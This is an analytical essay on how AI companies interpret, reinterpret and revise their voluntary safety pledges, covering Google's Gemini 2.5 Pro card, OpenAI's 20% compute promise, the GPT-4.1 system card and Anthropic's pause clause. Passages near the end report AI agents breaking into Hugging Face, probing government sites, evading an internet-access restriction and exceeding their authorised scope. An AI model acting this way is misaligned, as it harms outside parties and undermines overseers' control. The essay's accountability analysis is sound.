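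Small errors also weaken a charge. In their articles on the parliamentarians' letter, *Fortune* and TIME dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early. The letter said the first model card came a month after the release, but the gap was about three weeks. These errors don't change the substance of the charge, but they make it easy for the company to correct the dates and avoid answering the rest.

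### When an "experimental" model counts as released

Google's main defence in April was that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, and that it would publish a model card at the production launch. That policy would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred invited testers.

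But days earlier, as TIME points out, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get its "most intelligent model into more people's hands asap". The White House promise concerns public releases, and the Seoul text concerns models that a company deploys. A model that the whole public can use has been released and deployed in any ordinary sense of those words.

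Google didn't apply the policy consistently either. When it published the card on 16 April, it had changed only the model's label, from "experimental" to "preview", and PauseAI describes the two versions as essentially the same model. Google planned to publish a fuller technical report when the final version came out, and to do so "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might leave out versions adapted for programming or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original.

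The wording therefore doesn't support the claim that an experimental release doesn't count as a release. A better argument for Google would have been that it had promised a report but not a date. Instead, its spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that Google had broken its commitments.

### The protest and the parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI focused on a different omission. Under paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, a company has to explain what role outsiders such as governments play in assessing its models, even if they play none, so about the only way to break the promise is to say nothing. Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that Google had not answered when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

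PauseAI accused Google of explicitly violating paragraph VIII, but of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I, under which companies should assess a model before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The distinction is sound, because Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether to consider outside evaluations.

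PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the demonstration on 30 June as the group's biggest yet. The organisers had expected more than 100 people. Two days later a parliamentarian asked the British government whether it thought Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a minister in the technology department, replied in *Google* (2025) that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and was discussing safety frameworks with the developers. She welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether the company had kept its promise on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

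PauseAI's volunteers had meanwhile been writing to their representatives. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, had 60 signatories when the press reported it and now has 63. They include members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and asked for a definition of deployment that includes any model open to the public, a timetable for safety reports, and the names of each model's testers and the dates of their tests.

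Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes the company's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. The company said that, "as part of our development process", its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that this was true of Gemini 2.5. (AISI is the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.) Most readers would take this to mean that the institute had tested the model before its release. But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its outside testers.

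Google had therefore left a simple question from journalists unanswered for more than four months. It could argue that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and doesn't clearly require a separate explanation for each model, so a general description is enough. The text allows that reading, but it isn't a natural way to read a promise to explain who helps assess a company's models. Google also can't easily claim secrecy for something it then told a magazine. This is the best supported of the charges against Google, but it is still arguable, and the August answer at least partly made up for the omission.

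Google released its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, later in 2025. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, listed a model card among the documents released at launch. The letter may have contributed, but Google might have published the card on time anyway, since it had always said that full releases would have one.

### Early access for the UK's testing institute

Google's admission is also relevant to a promise that some developers reportedly made at Bletchley to let the UK's institute test their models before release. If Google made that promise, it appears to have clearly broken it by giving the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro after the public already had it.

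A breach is hard to show because there appears to be no public text that sets out what each company owed the institute, and press accounts of the agreement conflict. An accuser therefore can't tell whether the promise covered every new model or only some, how long before release access had to begin, or what kind of access the companies meant. They might have meant the version customers get, or one without safeguards, which would show much more about what the model can do.

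The 2024 report that three of four major developers had yet to give early access is evidence of an unmet expectation. It would prove a breach only if the promise applied to the models released in the preceding months. A company could answer that it was still negotiating the terms, or that it had agreed to testing in principle but not to a start date.

In a letter published by the US Senate (2024), five senators cited the report when they asked OpenAI to commit to giving US government agencies its next foundation model (a general model on which other products build) for testing before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that his company was working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement to provide early access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). This negotiation with the American institute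 did not settle what OpenAI owed the British one.

Google's access arrangements have varied from one model to the next. It gave the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, according to Nolan and Kahn, then provided 2.5 Pro only after release. It reportedly returned to giving access before release with Gemini 3 Pro. The institute evidently gets early access to some important models, but Google can still decide this for each release. In the Seoul text, the written promise it did sign, Google committed only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Providing 2.5 Pro only after release would therefore break the Bletchley promise as the press described it, but not the weaker Seoul promise.

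### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Over a period of four years, it would devote to this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute is computing power, which for AI comes mainly from specialised chips). OpenAI made this promise to the public on its own initiative. The promise looks far more precise than most of the White House commitments because it includes a number and a period.

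It was still unclear how much computing power OpenAI had promised, and by when. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source familiar with the team's work who said the company never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The promise might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and then most of the total in the fourth.

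If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, safety researchers would get the following under each reading, where a chip-year is one chip used for one year.

| Reading | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 2,000 chips | 2,000 chips | 8,000 chip-years |
| 5% every year | 500 chips | 500 chips | 2,000 chip-years |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 100 chips | 1,700 chips | 2,000 chip-years |
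| 2% a year, then the rest | 200 chips | 1,400 chips | 2,000 chip-years |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's promise commits it to four times as much computing power as the others. Under every reading, the promise covers a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so that amount becomes a smaller share of the company's total as it acquires more chips.

Six sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. A member of the team gave TechCrunch a similar account in May 2024, as excerpted by OODA Loop. All these sources were anonymous, and TechCrunch's may be one of Kahn's six, so the two reports may not be independent. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever,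 wrote publicly after he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The only published figure comes from a *New Yorker* investigation, which Tech Brew summarised in April 2026. It reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. If that is a share of the computing power secured by July 2023, it is far too little to satisfy the first two readings in the table, but the slowest readings would allow it in the early years. The four years end in July 2027, so on those readings most of the promise isn't due yet.

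OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it, so the team could no longer receive the rest of the promised computing power. Whether this broke the promise depends on who was supposed to get that computing power. The announcement presented the new team and the 20% together, and most readers naturally connected them. But OpenAI had also written that the 20% was for solving superintelligence alignment, and that it expected many teams to contribute. This wording gives some support to the claim that the promise wasn't to one team alone.

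OpenAI's next claim has less support. Five senators asked in July 2024 whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that it would continue to keep the promise, which now ran over multiple years. Sam Altman wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. That could include stopping today's chatbot from giving abusive answers, which is useful but isn't research on controlling a future system more intelligent than people.

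The senators had made this easier by paraphrasing the promise. Their question left out superintelligence, the four-year period and the restriction to computing power OpenAI had already secured, so the company could say yes without confirming the promise it had made. They also asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. If they had quoted the announcement and asked how much computing power had gone toward the promise so far, whether the answer was yes or no, a general assurance would clearly have been a refusal to answer.

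OpenAI arguably broke its promise. There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team was given too little computing power, and on the readings most favourable to the team, that was a breach. But if the promise gave OpenAI until July 2027 and let it divide the computing power among many teams, nobody can show a breach before then. Even then, an accuser would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and how much of it went to superintelligence alignment, and only OpenAI has those records.

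### GPT-4.1 without a system card

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, "there won't be a separate system card". OpenAI thus admitted that it had not published a card and did not plan to, so it couldn't defend itself by saying that the promise set no deadline. The only dispute is whether the promise covered GPT-4.1.

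That depends partly on whether the White House threshold stayed at its July 2023 level or rose with the industry. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI's own reason was that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But the public couldn't use those two models until two days after GPT-4.1 came out, so comparing GPT-4.1 with them doesn't show that it was below the industry frontier on the day of its release.

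OpenAI had also compared GPT-4.1 only with its own products, although the version of the commitments it signed refers to the whole industry. It could have argued more convincingly that Google claimed Gemini 2.5 Pro led the field by a wide margin, and that if this was true, GPT-4.1 was not more powerful than everything on the market. That argument works only if Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was labelled "experimental", counts as released.

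Kahn and Nolan explain why the missing report mattered. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, but the company judged them too low to prevent a release. It then promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable, writing in its launch post that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether the risks had grown along with the abilities. According to the encyclopedia article *GPT 4.1*, two outside teams, one led by the Oxford researcher Owain Evans, later found evidence that GPT-4.1 might be more misaligned than GPT-4o. A misaligned model is one inclined to act against its developer's intentions. These are good reasons to want a report, but they don't show that OpenAI had promised one, because the White House threshold depends on a model's overall power and not on its risks.

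TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI kept to its position when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, but also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish internal test results more often. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT the following month. A dispute over whether a company owes a report can easily last longer than the model is in use.

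The breach is arguable, because OpenAI probably owed a report only if the threshold was fixed.

### How companies redefine what they promised

In these cases the companies reinterpreted part of a written promise, without denying they had made it, so that their conduct didn't count as breaking it. Google didn't count an experimental release as a release. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, and it treated the 20% as meant for safety work in general. If the deadline is distant or missing, a company can also move the date and describe almost any failure as a delay.

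| Charge | Defence, or the best one available | Does the wording allow it? | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card late | The release was experimental | No, but no clause set a deadline | Arguable |
| Google didn't explain the government's part in testing | It did so in August, and the text sets no date | On a strained reading | Arguable, and the best supported |
| Developers withheld early access from the UK institute | They had not agreed to a date or a particular model | There is no public clause to check | Not shown |
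| OpenAI didn't provide the 20% | The promise was to all safety work, over several years | Yes on timing, only partly on the recipient | Arguable |
| OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 | It was not a frontier model | Only if the threshold moves | Arguable |

Journalists established most of the facts here, but every alleged breach can still reasonably be disputed. It was much easier to prove that xAI missed its 10 May 2025 deadline for finishing its safety framework, because the company had specified both the document and the date.

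When a company redefines a promise, an accuser can test the new definition by checking when it first appeared. OpenAI said in its original announcement that many teams would work on superintelligence alignment, so that statement deserves some weight. Its broader claim that the promise covered all safety work is harder to believe, because it came a year later, after the press had reported that the team never got its share.

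Asking the company to apply its definition to future cases also helps. If OpenAI excludes GPT-4.1 from the frontier, it should be able to describe a model that would be included. If Google thinks an experimental model needs no card, it can specify how many people may use such a model before it needs one. An answer wouldn't settle whether the company broke its earlier promise, but it would give the next accuser clearer wording to quote.

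## When a company rewrites its own promise

Google and OpenAI defended themselves by reinterpreting their promises without changing the wording. When a promise is in a company's own safety framework, the company can simply rewrite it. METR found that all twelve frameworks published by December 2025 provide for updates. Companies need some freedom to revise their frameworks as tests and safeguards improve, but that freedom means even a precise promise may last only until the company finds it too burdensome to keep.

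### Following a promise through its revisions

A company can replace a document without changing its web address, so anyone who wants to compare versions should save a dated copy of each one when it appears. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has copies of many pages, but not always from the week a reader needs. Anthropic has a single page with links to every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The Midas Project keeps logs of changes to companies' policies, which are most useful when a company edits a text without announcing it.

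Anthropic also publishes redlines, copies with the changes marked, for several versions. It lists none for version 3.0 of February 2026, the largest rewrite so far, though one would be of limited use because almost every line changed. For a full rewrite, it works better to list each promise in the old version, with its trigger and exceptions, and then look for it in the new one. Otherwise it's easy to miss a promise that was dropped. Footnotes need the same attention, because Anthropic has used them for some of its most important exceptions.

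A company's change log is a good guide to its revisions, but it is still the company's own account. Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the level for its models in 2023, and ASL-3 is a stricter set for more dangerous models, such as one that could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. By March 2025 it had decided not to keep that promise, which it admits and explains in the policy's change log. On its web page, however, Anthropic describes the same version as "minor updates". The note there lists two changes to the thresholds and a new promise to reconsider all of them whenever safeguards go up a level, but it doesn't mention the dropped promise.

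A reader can tell a clarification from a weakening by looking for conduct that would have broken the old promise but is allowed under the new one. If there is any, the promise is weaker in that respect, whatever the company calls the change. The table applies this test to six changes recorded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and is the latest version found.

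| Change | Anthropic's description | What it newly allows | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: full tests after six months of improvements to a model, not three | A way to avoid rushed tests | Longer gaps between full tests | Weaker |
| March 2025: no promise to define ASL-4 tests before training ASL-3 models | Simpler, since thresholds don't fall into neat levels | Training an ASL-3 model without ASL-4 tests | Weaker, though Anthropic added a higher threshold for weapons |
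| May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | A "minor revision" to a footnote | Meeting the standard without defences against staff with access to the systems that process model weights | Weaker |
| April 2026: a statement that Anthropic may pause in cases the policy doesn't list | A clarification | Nothing | Clarification |
| April 2026: an outside trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | A new power for the trust | Nothing, and ignoring a request now breaks the policy | Stronger |
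| July 2026: unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 staff, not to everyone with regular clearance | Protection for very sensitive details as the company grows | Withholding details from some cleared staff | Weaker |

A weaker promise isn't always a worse one. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit, and it then extended the limit to six months. It argued that the short interval had led to hasty tests, and a thorough test twice a year may well reveal more than a rushed one every quarter. But extending a deadline after missing it still weakens the deadline. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The new version of the policy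 dropped the fixed margin. Outsiders would probably never have learned of these lapses if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them.

The timing of a change is also evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights. Its reason, which may be true, was that the weapons risk comes from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. But Anthropic made the change just before the standard was due to apply, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use.

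Anthropic has also changed its rule for revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 2.2 (2025), the company promised to publish the new text before any changes took effect. Since version 3.0, it can publish on the day they take effect, so outsiders may get no chance to object beforehand.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect of the RSP". Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, understood it as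 a promise to stop building if the tools became too capable to control.

In the 2023 version, Anthropic also refused to treat competitors' conduct as an excuse when deciding which safety level a model needed. If other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

By 2025 the duty was more detailed. If Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 security and couldn't yet provide it, the company would not train another model as capable or more so. "[W]e will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", Anthropic wrote. If interim measures failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. But a footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards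 and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced the general duty with promises that depend on competitors. There are two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
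- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to finish highly capable models, and one competitor has poor safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe. Yet this is when competition is most intense and a promise to pause would matter most. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic would have had to delay unless it invoked the footnote's exception, which required a dangerous competitor. Now it doesn't have to pause at all unless it has clear evidence about its competitors.

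Both promises also depend on what counts as "highly capable". In February 2026 this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. It now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if overall progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. The threshold isn't met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing, however much they contribute. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it has found hard to define. The difficulty is real, but a promise to delay is weaker if the company can keep redefining what triggers it.

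Version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't list. This rules out the strange reading that the company may pause only when the policy requires it. But it creates no duty to pause, since Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it, and still keep its promise.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) treated version 3.0 as the end of the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. That is mostly right, although the pledge still applies in the two situations above.

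### What Anthropic promised instead

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced two kinds of document, one of which, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals, "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress. It will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it can't reach it. One early goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. By 2 April Anthropic had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. A launch is easy to check but is weak evidence that security has improved.

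Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of all its public models and some internal ones. In each report it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, whether a model has crossed one of the thresholds in the company's recommendations for the industry, and where its own safeguards fall short of those recommendations. The first report came out in February 2026, so a second was due by late August, a deadline anyone can check.

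External review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. People inside or close to the company judge whether a report meets these conditions. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its current models didn't require such a review, though it was running trials. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy, has been able to request an external review of any report.

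The new policy is therefore stricter about reporting but looser about what the company must do after an alarming report. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether to go ahead. If they argue mainly that competitors create the danger anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the decision. That is a useful check, but the policy never requires them to refuse.

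### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but the policy climate moved towards competitiveness and economic growth. Third, it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements at the higher safety levels.

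To illustrate the last point, Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that reaching a security level called SL5 is "currently not possible". But version 3.0 recommends security at roughly SL4, one level lower, even for its most dangerous category of model. RAND's judgement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would have been unable to meet the standard it now recommends to others.

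Anthropic also considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because a company that kept the word "pause" but quietly lowered the standard that triggers it would mislead the public more than one that openly weakened its commitment.

Anthropic may have been about to cross a threshold when it rewrote its policy, but that threshold would probably not have forced a pause, even if a sceptic might suspect it was the reason for the change. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 has no such threshold. Crossing it would have required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already introduced, and a written case that it had dealt with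 the risks of a misaligned model. Anthropic published a report much like that, also on 10 February. The demanding requirements were at the next level up, and Anthropic says it rewrote the policy before reaching that level because it might not have been able to comply.

### What happens if a competitor is less careful

Other frameworks have similar clauses. Google's already had one when OpenAI added its own to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

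| Framework | What a competitor has to do | What the company may then do | Conditions on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, early 2025 | Not adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own | None in the clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, stay more protective than the competitor |
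| Anthropic, May 2025 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and pose a serious risk | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Be close enough that Anthropic has no significant lead | Continue without a strong argument that the risk is contained | Explain the decision in a Risk Report, with board and trust approval if competitors are a major part of the case |

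OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited of the four. OpenAI must announce publicly that it is using the clause, so outsiders would know. It must remain more careful than the competitor, but if the competitor had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet that requirement. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether overall risk had increased. That test makes relaxing the rules easier to justify, because a dangerous system adds less to the total risk when another is already on the market.

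The clause matters because the rules it lets OpenAI relax are fairly strong. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards even during development.

These rules may also change soon. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI planned to revise them after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the Critical level, in this case to the hacking abilities of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Anyone comparing the next version with the April 2025 one should check whether it keeps all four conditions on the clause about competitors and still requires safeguards for Critical models during development.

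### Should a promise be hard to revise?

The main defence of these clauses is that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on. Anthropic goes further and argues that a pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The strength of this argument depends on the risk. If four companies sell equally capable models without safeguards, withdrawing one does almost nothing to stop someone who wants help with a biological weapon, because they can use another. Withdrawing a model can do more to prevent accidents. Suppose each company has an independent 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident with its own model. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If one company stops for the year, the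 chance falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, a reduction of roughly a quarter. These numbers are invented, and a pause could raise the risk at the other companies if they hurried to take advantage of it. But a company's own accidents still do harm when its competitors are careless, so a clause about competitors is harder to justify for accidents than for misuse.

Defenders also argue that punishing companies for honest revision teaches them to promise nothing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a version of this view, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise on paper that it won't follow. They are right about the incentive, since a company that never promised to pause can't be criticised for abandoning that promise. But critics can praise a company for publishing a clear account of a change and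 still object to the change. GovAI also worries that competitors will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, in which case tolerating revision would also do harm.

Some supporters of the policy deny that firm commitments were ever the point. According to the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the aims of such policies didn't depend "on commitments being ironclad". If governments wanted to act, they could treat companies' existing practices as the minimum for regulation, and if they didn't, those practices might be the best available. Commenters on another copy of the post argued about whether earlier writing on such policies had promised that a company would pause even if it was the only one to do so. One side pointed out that the earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. The other replied that a plain promise to delay "if needed" would be an odd way to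 say that a company would delay only if others did. Few members of the public would have guessed at that condition from the sentence Anthropic published in 2023.

Anthropic's record partly supports critics who say that a promise gives no assurance if its author can revise it when it begins to bind. Anthropic credits the old policy with making it develop better filters for dangerous content, because it needed them to comply with ASL-3. It also applied safeguards when it wasn't sure that a model had crossed the threshold. The promise therefore changed the company's behavior, at what it calls reasonable cost. But Anthropic gave up the general promise when it expected meeting the next level to be much more expensive or even impossible. A revisable promise can be useful when keeping it is moderately expensive, but it offers little protection in the extreme case, where people most wanted the promise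 to pause to hold.

Anthropic wants the public goals in its Roadmap to have the same effect inside the company as its old duties did. But its best example of that effect comes from a rule that made safeguards a condition of releasing a model. The Roadmap sets no such condition, which makes it harder to believe that the new goals will work as well.

### The pauses of 2026

Within months of version 3.0, both companies did stop some of their work. OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its newest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Axios's August report. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests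 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

In September, OpenAI announced another, broader pause after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. The pause covered training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents involving US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*).

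No written pledge clearly required any of this. The White House commitments contain no promise to pause. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model applies only if a company can't reduce the risk below its threshold, and OpenAI resumed its August training after adding controls. Anthropic's policy at the time required a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors, and Anthropic hadn't announced that it was in either one. The policy's 2025 version wouldn't clearly have required the pause either, because its duty to pause applied when a model became too capable for the safeguards in place, not after a security incident.

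OpenAI's framework comes closest. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. Its rule on safeguards during development would require much the same for a Critical model, which OpenAI later decided Astra was. The rule could explain the pause, but so could OpenAI's discovery less than three weeks earlier that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

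The framework might also have required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. If the model was as capable as its predecessor, OpenAI had promised to sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before releasing it. A model that has strong hacking skills and exceeds its authority plausibly poses such a risk. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient, so if it had released the model with a few extra filters, outsiders would have struggled to prove a breach.

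These events partly support the defenders. Anthropic paused even though it had given up its general promise to do so, which shows that a company can exercise restraint without a firm promise. But both companies acted alone, which suggests that they thought stopping was worthwhile even if competitors continued. The danger came from their own systems, and the argument about competitors is weakest there. Pauses of a few weeks can't show whether either company would pause long enough to lose its position.

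The critics' central claim still holds, because it concerns what outsiders can rely on. The original promise was to stop before a model became too dangerous for its safeguards, but the companies stopped after their systems had caused trouble. They also chose which work to stop and when to resume. OpenAI said it would end the September pause once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but no published threshold lets outsiders judge whether that confidence is justified.

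## What loose wording costs in public pressure

When a company can reinterpret or rewrite a promise and no court will enforce it, outsiders have to rely on public pressure: bad press, lost customers, unhappy staff, and voters who want a law. Loose wording could weaken that pressure. Critics may be unable to say whether a company broke its promise, and the company may answer every charge by pointing to one small act. Criticism may fall mostly on the companies that disclose most. The pledge may also make a law seem unnecessary. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and much of it comes from industries that outsiders can observe more easily than AI.

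### Missing dates, small acts and uneven scrutiny

When xAI missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework, the Midas Project could report that the date had passed without the document. The White House commitments have no deadlines. Two press reviews of them, in *MIT Technology Review* and *Transformer*, appeared around the first anniversary of the signing, which was a reasonable time to ask companies what they had done, but the reviews had no missed deadline to report.

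A dated promise is easier to report on, but the reports may not do more harm to the company, since xAI still published the final version months late.

Broad wording also lets a company meet a large aim with a small act. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme on health, safety and the environment, is an extreme example. One of its codes required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Similarly, the scorecard on the White House commitments gave Meta its point for protecting children because it worked with two charities.

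Reading the text is enough to show that such acts satisfy the wording. The claim that they also satisfy the public rests mostly on argument. A campaigner can always reply that the act was trivial, but then has to convince people of how much would have been enough, which is harder than showing that a company did nothing.

The effect of disclosure depends on who is scrutinising the company. Anthropic itself disclosed that it once finished its tests three days late, which is how outsiders know. xAI had published a numerical honesty threshold, so a writer for the Midas Project could report that a new xAI model exceeded it. That report would have been impossible if xAI had never set a threshold. Graders, however, tend to penalise silence, as Wang and colleagues did. A secretive company therefore does badly in scorecards but is a harder target for a story about a broken promise. It isn't known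 which matters more to companies.

### Whether a pledge makes a law seem unnecessary

Wang and colleagues warn that a company can make a public commitment, change nothing, and still appear to have taken significant action. If voters and officials believe the company has acted, they may stop asking for a law. *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats the White House commitments as confirmation that self-regulation is "a viable solution" for such a new field. The article is evidence that at least one commentator drew this kind of conclusion from the commitments, but not that the argument changed anyone's mind.

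The best evidence that voluntary action can weaken demand for regulation comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) argue that companies can use modest voluntary programmes to head off stricter rules. They ran experiments on voters, government officials, and activists recruited with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organisation. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

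In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra explains that companies try to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are already solving the problem, so that costly regulation looks unnecessary. This worked even on activists, who might seem the hardest group to reassure. The effect on officials may matter most, since they can act on their opinions directly.

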